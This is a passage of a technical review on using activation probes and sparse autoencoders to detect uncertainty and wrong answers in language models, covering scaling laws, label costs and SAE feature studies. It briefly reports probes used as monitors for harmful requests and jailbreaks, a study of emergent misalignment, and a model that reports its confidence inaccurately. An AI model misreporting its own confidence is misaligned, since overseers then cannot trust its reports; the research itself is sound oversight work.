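The second result, for a trillion parameters, lies far outside the fitted range, since the largest model measured is about 14 times smaller. The law did reasonably well over a proportionally larger jump, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. But its predictions in that test missed by a median of 0.010, nearly a third of the probe error it predicts at a trillion.

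The choice of family matters even more. The last two columns below apply each family's fitted constants to a trillion parameters.

| Family | Largest model probed | Error multiplier per doubling | B | Floor at 1,000 billion | Labels to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.86 | 3,400 | 0.033 | 4,900 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 0.76 | 400 | 0.008 | 600 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.79 | 1,250 | 0.014 | 1,900 |
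| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.93 | 1,450 | 0.052 | 2,000 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 0.89 | 2,850 | 0.046 | 4,000 |

The floors differ by a factor of more than six and the label counts by a factor of eight. Part of the spread comes from families with too few sizes to determine the slope. When Wu and Wei fitted only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 don't cover that wide a range of sizes.

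It is also unclear what N should be for mixture-of-experts models, which include most open models near a trillion parameters. For Kimi K2, counting only the 32 billion active parameters raises the predicted floor from 0.033 to 0.070 and the number of labels from 4,900 to about 25,000.

Wu and Wei have some evidence on this from two small models. The Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters had an error of 0.044. The trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion, so it performed like an ordinary model of about 13 billion. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters performed like an ordinary model of about 15 billion. Both equivalent sizes are closer to the total than to the active count on a logarithmic scale, but two models aren't enough to predict what size of ordinary model Kimi K2 would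 match.

Probe error depends on training as well as model size. With 100,000 labels, the error on chat versions of Qwen2.5 was 0.60 to 0.87 times the error on the base models, so a formula fitted to base models overestimates the error for the models people use. During the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model. Flagship models get far more training than OLMo 3 7B, and the laws have no term for the amount of training.

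### Other comparisons across sizes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad reply could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They then repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. At each size, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models set up to do the same monitoring.

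That is encouraging for using probes in larger models, but it doesn't show the steady improvement that Wu and Wei found. Three models from different families can't establish a trend, and a subject such as medicine may be easy to read from the activations of any competent model.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved probes trained on synthetic conversations. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B itself when it was prompted to act as a monitor. The laws give every label the same weight, so a label count taken from them doesn't account for how well the labelled examples match real use.

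Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fitted probes for grammaticality on 25 models ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using 1,600 sentences per probe. They conclude that a wide range of models represent grammaticality in a form that a very simple probe can read.

### Why truth is an easier target than uncertainty

Truth, grammar and high stakes are properties of a text, so one set of labels works for every model. Wu and Wei could reuse their labelled statements on 59 models, including the mixture-of-experts and chat models. But a correctness label depends on what the model answered. If one model says that Darnell served in the Army and another says the Marines, the same question is a positive example for the first and a negative one for the second. So each new model has to answer the questions, and someone has to grade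 its answers.

A deeper reason to doubt that the truth laws carry over is that a larger model has learned more facts, which by itself makes true statements easier to tell from false ones. Another of Wu and Wei's tasks, on sycophancy, gives some indication of how much this matters. A user makes a claim, the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. The claims come from the same table of facts, but only from those that the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B correctly classified as true or false.

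At 0.5 billion parameters, the fitted error floors for the two tasks are similar, 0.15 for sycophancy and 0.17 for truth. At 72 billion, they are 0.020 for sycophancy and 0.058 for truth. This suggests that much of the remaining error on the truth task comes from facts the models don't know, although the comparison isn't clean because the wording differs and a small model passes some of the filter by luck.

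A model's wrong answers come largely from facts it hasn't learned. A truth probe has little information to use on those facts, however large the model is. An uncertainty probe could still work if the model's activations encode that the fact is missing, but the truth task doesn't test for that. The falling error on truth is therefore weak evidence that correctness probes improve with model size. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with correctness labels on several sizes of one model family.

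### Making and grading correctness labels

Researchers can grade multiple-choice and mathematics answers against an answer key, but they usually have another language model grade free text, with people checking a sample, and the grader's mistakes end up in the labels. Dropping doubtful cases gives cleaner labels. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how high the stakes were on a scale of 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. They dropped everything rated 4 to 7 and everything with a confidence below 8, then labelled some examples by hand and found that they mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But they filtered the test data in the same way, so the probes were never tested on borderline cases. A correctness study that dropped partly right answers would overstate how well its probes work for the same reason.

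Noisy labels may also make the trend with model size harder to see. The labels in Wu and Wei's policy-violation task come from a mix of human votes, category lists and language models' judgements. Probe errors on this task differ from the fitted line by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five tasks, and Wu and Wei suspect that noisy labels are the cause. With the 72-billion-parameter model, a probe needs 88,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on this task, about 30 times as many as on the truth task, though the policy-violation task may just be harder.

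Even a perfect grader leaves some noise, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Sampling many answers per question, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces this noise. If the true share of correct answers is μ, the standard error of an estimate from k answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}}$$

For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is 0.05 with 100 answers and 0.16 with 10. To test whether the extra answers helped, Yang and colleagues drew progressively smaller subsets, down to 10, from 200 answers per question. For most models and datasets, the Brier scores and the ranking of the methods were stable by 100 answers, and in many cases with fewer.

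This makes sense, because sampling noise adds the same amount, μ(1 − μ)/k, to every method's expected score. With 10 answers, that is at most 0.025 per question. However, the result applies to the answers used for scoring, and training a probe may be different. For a probe that reads only the question, 100 answers to one question still provide only one activation vector. With a fixed grading budget, it is probably better to grade one answer to each of many questions than many answers to a few.

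### When errors are rare

Training a correctness probe requires examples of wrong answers, and good models don't produce many. If a model errs on 2% of questions, collecting 500 errors takes about 25,000 graded answers. At a minute per answer, a person would need more than 400 hours to grade them, and the next version of the model would require a new set of graded answers.

Small test sets are also misleading because they contain few wrong answers. If a model answers 2% of questions incorrectly, a test of 1,000 questions would contain about 20 wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.80 measured on that test would have a standard error of about 0.06. With 500 wrong answers, the standard error would be about 0.01.

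The shortage already affects fairly small models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b answered 95.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly. If the 7,473 training problems are as hard as the test problems, the model would get only about 320 of them wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the same model was right 3.9% of the time, so correct answers are scarce instead.

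Grading mistakes also do much more harm when the model rarely errs. Suppose a grader is wrong 6% of the time, which is how often Srey and colleagues' grader disagreed with a human on SciQ, and it grades 25,000 answers from a model that errs on 2% of them. It correctly marks 470 answers as wrong, but it also marks 1,470 right answers as wrong. About three quarters of the answers labeled wrong are therefore right. A perfect probe would have an AUROC of only about 0.62 against these labels, compared with 0.94 if the model were wrong half the time.

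The remedy takes fairly little work. A person can recheck only the 1,940 answers that the grader marked as wrong, which are 8% of the total. This would miss only the 30 real errors that the grader also missed.

The truth laws predict that larger models need fewer labels, but larger models also make fewer mistakes, so finding each error takes more grading. Going from 72 billion to a trillion parameters cuts the predicted number of labels by a factor of 3.5. If the error rate falls by the same factor, say from 7% to 2%, the number of answers to grade stays the same. If a correctness probe needed 4,900 labels at a trillion parameters, half of them errors, an error rate of 2% would mean grading more than 120,000 answers.

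Collecting errors to train a probe takes fewer graded answers when the questions are harder. gpt-oss-20b gets a third of the difficult science questions in GPQA wrong, so 500 errors would take about 1,500 graded answers. But Yang and colleagues had only 348 GPQA questions for training, and a probe trained on expert science questions may not transfer to the easier ones that users ask.

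## Sparse autoencoder features for uncertainty in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters

Probes for very capable models take a lot of work to train, mainly because someone has to collect and grade enough wrong answers. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels and need them only to search through its features. Most SAE work on uncertainty uses models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, probably because two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, provide ready-made SAEs for every layer of models in that range.

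### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, a rule that sets most values to zero, and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per feature. Under JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope, a number below the feature's learned threshold becomes zero and a number above it stays as it is. The decoder then multiplies each remaining strength by the feature's direction and adds up the results:

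$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here a lists the feature strengths, θ the thresholds, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖a‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. Other SAEs use different rules, such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

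A toy example has an activation vector with two entries and an SAE with three features. The features represent film titles, with direction (1, 0); unfamiliar names, with direction (0, 1); and dates, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero, every threshold is 0.5 and λ is 0.2.

- For an obscure film, x is (1.5, 2.0). The encoder gives 1.5, 2.0 and −2.5, and the threshold removes the last. The reconstruction is exact, and the two active features make the loss 0.40.
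- For a famous film, x is (2.0, 0.3). The encoder gives 2.0, 0.3 and −1.44, and only the film feature survives. The reconstruction is (2.0, 0), with an error of 0.09 and a loss of 0.29. Keeping the weak "unfamiliar name" value would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.40.

In the second case the SAE throws away a weak signal that a probe on the original vector could still use.

Real SAEs are much larger. For *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features for a vector of 4,096 entries. About 85 features are active at a time, and they account for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

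Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few features, which doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on synthetic data where the true features are known. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. So a feature that looks like uncertainty needs testing against the model's behaviour.

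### Searching for features by contrast

To find an uncertainty feature, a researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts and compares how often each feature is active. Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The score of feature j for unknown names is

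$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where f is the share of prompts on which the feature is active at the last token of the name. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones has a score of 0.75 for players. If its score for films is only 0.30, its overall score is 0.30, because Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. This rules out features that respond only to obscure athletes, for example. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

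Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features for each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. With so many features, some will separate two sets of prompts by chance, so researchers have to test the features they select on names they did not use in the search. Ferrando and colleagues set aside 40% of their names for this.

How often a feature activates is a poor measure for features that are active on almost every prompt but vary in strength. To find features that predict errors in the chat models, Ferrando and colleagues took the difference in each feature's average strength between right and wrong answers and divided it by the standard error of that difference. They read the activations just before the answer began and left out questions that the model refused to answer. They found their feature for undisclosed facts this way.

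### Features for known and unknown names

The best features worked across all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on grading the model's answers, which can be lucky guesses.

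They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question about unknown names of all four types, and it also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model invented a birth date for the non-existent player Wilson Brown. Google trained these SAEs on the base model, so chat training seems to have tied refusal to a recognition signal the base model already had.

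These interventions were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. They show that the direction can cause a refusal, but not that it does so at its normal strength. The opposite experiment gives better evidence. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2-billion-parameter model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this is a reason not to assume that one feature controls refusal in a model a hundred times larger.

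The unknown-name feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads paid less attention to the name, even when the name was famous.

The features are much more weakly linked to what the model says about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed its answers only slightly. A model can therefore have a strong internal signal of whether it knows a name and still report its confidence inaccurately.

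A feature that tracks whether the model recognises a name would probably also miss errors like Claude 3.5 Haiku's about Andrej Karpathy, where the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. Such errors are likely to make up a larger share of the total in models that recognise nearly every name.

### Separating uncertainty from incorrectness

Ferrando and colleagues' search for errors could not distinguish an uncertainty signal from a correctness signal. Patel and colleagues could tell the two apart because they sorted answers by both confidence and correctness. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on half of the MMLU test, about 7,000 questions. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy over the four options as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and dropped the middle half.

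Patel and colleagues then made two comparisons for each feature. The first compared uncertain with confident answers, all of them correct, to find features for uncertainty. The second compared wrong with right answers, all of them confident, to find features for incorrectness. They kept features that were significantly stronger on the uncertain or wrong answers, and called a feature "confounded" if it passed both tests.

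| Feature group | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 |

To find out what the features do, the researchers suppressed them at the last token. They ran the activation through the SAE, set the chosen features to zero, and added the resulting change in the SAE's output to the original activation. This preserves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They tested up to five features per layer from each group.

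Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer, layer 31, lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. In Gemma, the largest drop from suppressing one uncertainty feature was 8.7 points. Patel and colleagues call this group of features functionally essential. But a feature in the last layer may simply help to produce the answer letter, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the feature to represent uncertainty.

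Suppressing incorrectness features changed accuracy by an average of only −0.03 points over 137 features in Llama and −0.01 points over 195 in Gemma. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about their errors but do not use it.

Many of these features may also not track errors at all. The study used a threshold of p < 0.05 and did not correct for the number of tests. If the test was two-sided, about 250 of every 10,000 irrelevant features would pass it in the right direction by chance, and Llama had only 255 incorrectness features. A classifier trained on this group also predicted correctness barely better than chance on new questions. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label. Most of the others were relabeled as confounded, so at least some of them probably carry a weak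 uncertainty signal. The study therefore gives good evidence of uncertainty signals but little evidence of a separate correctness signal.

For the confounded group, Patel and colleagues selected the features whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed these features together on the other half of MMLU, with randomly chosen features as a control.

| Features suppressed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
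|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to about 77 more correct answers out of 7,021 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. The same features, without being reselected, also raised accuracy slightly on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and RACE. Patel and colleagues conclude that confounded features harm the output.

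Entropy fell much more than accuracy rose, and the fall is not clearly an improvement. A model that puts 96% on one option and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.21. Llama ended up roughly that confident on average while answering 63% of questions correctly. Suppressing these features seems to have removed most of the uncertainty in the model's answers without correcting most of its mistakes.

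Reading the confounded features is more useful than suppressing them. Patel and colleagues trained a logistic regression on just three of these features, from layer 18 of Llama, to predict whether an answer would be correct. The system abstained when the predicted probability was too low.

| Rule for answering | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
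| Model may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% |
| Predicted chance at least 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| Predicted chance at least 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| Predicted chance at least 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| Predicted chance at least 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |

The three features did 2.3 points better than the model's own "I don't know" at nearly the same coverage. But Patel and colleagues did not run the abstention test with output entropy, which requires no SAE. Entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.787 for the three features, so it would probably work about as well.

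The features have the advantage of being available a little over halfway through the model. This saves little computation on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one token long. It might matter more for long answers, but Patel and colleagues tested only multiple choice.

### Competing features and hedging words

In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) looked for uncertainty in the relations between features, because an uncertain model may represent several possible answers at once. Two features are rivals if one tends to be weak when the other is strong. The study used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 400 PopQA questions. For half of the questions, 20 sampled answers varied a lot, and for the other half they varied little.

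Rivalry was significantly stronger on the uncertain questions at two of the 13 layers tested, layers 0 and 12. The result at layer 0 is hard to interpret as uncertainty. Harshavardhan describes this layer as coming before any attention, but the last token's vector would then contain no information about the rest of the question. If the layer does include some attention, the difference could still come from wording, because the two groups may contain different kinds of question.

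Harshavardhan also steered the model at layer 10 along the difference between two rival features. This changed 20% of outputs, compared with 14% for random directions, but the difference in rivalry between the two groups had not been significant at that layer. A rivalry score for single questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69, well below the 0.81 for the probability of the top token. Rivalry is an interesting hypothesis, but these results come from one author, one small model and one dataset, and it is not yet a useful signal.

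Galichin and colleagues studied hedging in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out long reasoning. They chose ten words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", that appear far more often in DeepSeek R1's reasoning than in reference solutions. They then looked for features whose activity is concentrated between two tokens before these words and three tokens after. They reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

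Strengthening some of these features improved the model's answers. Strengthening feature 61104, which Galichin and colleagues give as an example of uncertainty, raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. It also raised the MATH-500 score from 93.2% to 95.0%, but they had selected features partly by their effect on MATH-500, so some of that gain may be luck.

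These results don't show that feature 61104 tracks how unsure the model is. Galichin and colleagues started their search from hedging words, so they may have found features for writing in a hesitant style. They did not test whether the features predict wrong answers.

Their comparison with the base model is more relevant to frontier-size models, many of which write long reasoning. None of the 46 features had a close match in an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B before its reasoning training. After they adapted that SAE to the reasoning model and its data, 51 to 60% of the features had a match, depending on the order of the steps. An SAE trained on a base model may therefore miss some features that matter in a reasoning model, although the name-recognition features are present in base models.

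### Whether SAEs do better than probes

An SAE computes its features from the same activation vector that a probe reads, so it can't add information. It could still help if it had already learned the right features, because a classifier would then need fewer labels and might rely less on coincidences in the training set.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE features on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether an answer to a science question was right. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations.

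In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to those methods made the final result slightly worse on average. The SAE probe did best on validation data in only 14 of the 113 tasks. The researchers then tried conditions that should favour SAEs, with very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and found no average improvement in any of them.

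SAE probes also often did worse when the test data changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The feature depended on the English words, while an ordinary probe transferred better.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

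Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information, as in the toy example. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC on the new data fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Other studies have found an advantage for SAEs. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that classifiers using SAE features beat those using hidden activations in safety-related tasks, and that the features transferred from Gemma 2 2B to the 9-billion-parameter chat model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology.

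The choice of baseline probably explains some of the disagreement. The Anthropic team took the maximum over all the tokens in a prompt for both SAE features and raw activations, which works well for SAE features but badly for raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks, SAE probes that used all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens, through a learned weighting. They also point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared their SAE features only with single-token probes.

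In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree that the baseline matters. They caution that the models, data and feature selection also differ, so nobody can yet attribute the whole disagreement to the baseline.

The negative results are more convincing, because they cover many more tasks and use stronger baselines. But they mostly concern properties of the text, such as its topic or intent, and uncertainty could be different. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of features and probes for correctness, using GPT-2 Small. No single feature out of 24,576 explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%.

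That result compares one feature with a probe that uses the whole vector, in a very weak model. Patel and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 8B suggests that a few features can come close to a full probe. Their three features had an AUROC of 0.79 on MMLU, and Dakhmouche and colleagues' linear probe had 0.81 on the same benchmark and model, although the set-ups differ. But neither result is a reason to train an SAE if the only goal is to predict wrong answers.

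### Signals that nobody thought to label

The main argument for SAEs is discovery. A probe combines everything that predicts its label into one score, so a correctness probe might mix recognition of a name, the difficulty of the question and the spread over possible answers. An SAE may represent these as separate features that a researcher can inspect.

In the data Smith and colleagues used, only the harmless requests contained questions, so one of the features that best separated them from the harmful requests was a feature that responded to question marks. They removed this difference, which probably helped the ordinary probe too, and they doubt they would have noticed it with probes alone.

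An SAE isn't strictly necessary for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human-written from AI-written text by responding to punctuation. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same flaw. The SAE was more convenient because public sites already provide descriptions of many features.

None of the four studies here used sparse autoencoders to find a kind of uncertainty that the researchers had not defined in advance, so the method's ability to do this remains largely unproven. Ferrando and colleagues came closest. When they searched for errors, they found a feature for undisclosed facts, which their labels did not mention, but they were already looking for uncertainty. Patel and colleagues started from output entropy, Harshavardhan from variation among answers, and Galichin and colleagues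 from hedging words.

Finding an uncertainty feature also depends on the SAE having learned it. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent, because an SAE can spread one concept over several features or fold it into a more specific one. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no uncertainty signal.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known. They consider an SAE more worthwhile when the same features can be used for many questions. For a very large model, it therefore makes sense to train a correctness probe first and then use an SAE, if one already exists, to investigate what the probe responds to.

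## How many features a very large model needs

Nobody knows how many features a frontier-size model has. The largest SAEs whose sizes have been published have 16 million and 34 million features, one to two thousand times as many as a single-layer SAE in Gemma Scope. The researchers who trained the larger one think they are probably still orders of magnitude short of the full number. To find an uncertainty signal, though, a dictionary (the set of features an SAE has learned) only needs to contain the features that represent it. How large the dictionary must be depends on how often the signal occurs and whether it is one signal or many.

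### Dictionaries for large models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features are active on a token on average, and the SAE's reconstruction explains at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text.

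Templeton and colleagues report no feature for the model's own uncertainty. The closest is a feature for errors in code, which responds to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to typos in English prose. When they strengthened it while the model was reading correct code, the model continued with an invented error message. The feature tracks mistakes in code rather than doubt about an answer the model is about to give.

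In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. The paper is mainly about how to train large SAEs, and its main results don't include an uncertainty feature. The researchers also tested whether their SAEs had learned the features they expected a good SAE to have. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and language, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the label. These predictions improved during training, although the SAE never saw the labels. Anyone with access to GPT-4's activations could run the same test with labels for uncertainty.

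Later dictionaries are not always larger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, with 64 active on each token. The paper is about misbehaviour that spreads after fine-tuning, not uncertainty.

The open models have less documentation. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes an SAE for one intermediate layer, trained on chat conversations. It shows clusters of features for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge and the sounds of words, but doesn't give the dictionary size or name an uncertainty feature.

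For DeepSeek R1, Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning and another on mathematics. It doesn't state their sizes either, but it mentions a feature numbered 24186 in the general SAE, which must therefore have at least 24,000 features. Goodfire discusses features for backtracking, division and answering quickly. It brings up uncertainty only to explain why R1 went back to its original behaviour when some features were strengthened too much. Goodfire suggests that the model may recognise its own confusion and correct course, but doesn't identify a feature that would do this. Its account of Kimi K2 Thinking is mainly about engineering and doesn't mention uncertainty.

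This is weak evidence that the features are absent. Templeton and colleagues searched mostly with prompts on topics they cared about, such as deception, bias and biological weapons, and nobody can inspect 34 million features by hand. Any of these dictionaries could contain an uncertainty feature that nobody has looked for.

### Rare concepts need more features

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They checked whether each dictionary had a feature for each word and compared the results with how often the word appears in text similar to the training data.

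The result was similar in all four categories. A dictionary has about an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency is

$$f \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where N is the number of features that ever become active. The measured frequency was consistently slightly lower than this. A dictionary with 12 million active features therefore has roughly even odds of containing a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, it would need about a billion.

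The formula counts only live features because many features in large SAEs are dead. Both teams call a feature dead if it doesn't activate on any of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
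| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest Claude dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. GPT-4's dictionary has half as many features as the largest Claude one but more live ones. Gao and colleagues kept most features alive by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

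Even the count of live features becomes unreliable in very large dictionaries. A feature that activates once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so the usual test would almost always class it as dead. A team with a billion-feature dictionary would need a far larger sample to count its live features.

### The error that more features can't remove

Reconstruction error is another way to measure how complete a dictionary is. Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted the error as a function of n, the number of features, and k, the number active on each token:

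$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is useless. With 128 active features, the formula becomes

$$L \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

Only the first term depends on the size of the dictionary, and doubling the number of features cuts it by 14%. The second is a floor that remains however many features the SAE has. The total error is then:

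- 0.28 with 1 million features;
- 0.23 with 16 million;
- 0.20 with 1 billion;
- 0.18 with no limit on the number of features.

Going from 16 million features to a billion would therefore reduce the error by only about 0.03, if the fit holds that far. Each doubling of k, the number of active features, lowers the error floor by only about 6%, and the law applies only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector.

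The floor surprised Gao and colleagues. They suggest that activations may contain noise, or structure that an SAE can't express as a sum of a few directions. Goodfire also notes in its Llama 3.3 70B work that early evidence suggests scale isn't the only reason reconstruction is incomplete.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. A more common measure compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues consider this measure misleading because zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well.

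An SAE could miss an uncertainty signal, as the SAEs in Smith and colleagues' tests missed some of the information about harmful requests. One can check this directly by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation and training a probe on the difference. If that probe can separate sure answers from unsure ones, the SAE has missed at least some of the signal.

Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size with the same architecture as GPT-4, keeping 32 features active. The larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This suggests that a trillion-parameter model would need even more features, but the results don't establish how many.

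### Splitting and absorption

The total number of features in a dictionary overstates the number of separate concepts it has learned, because a larger dictionary may divide one concept among several features. A San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also have some new features, including a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

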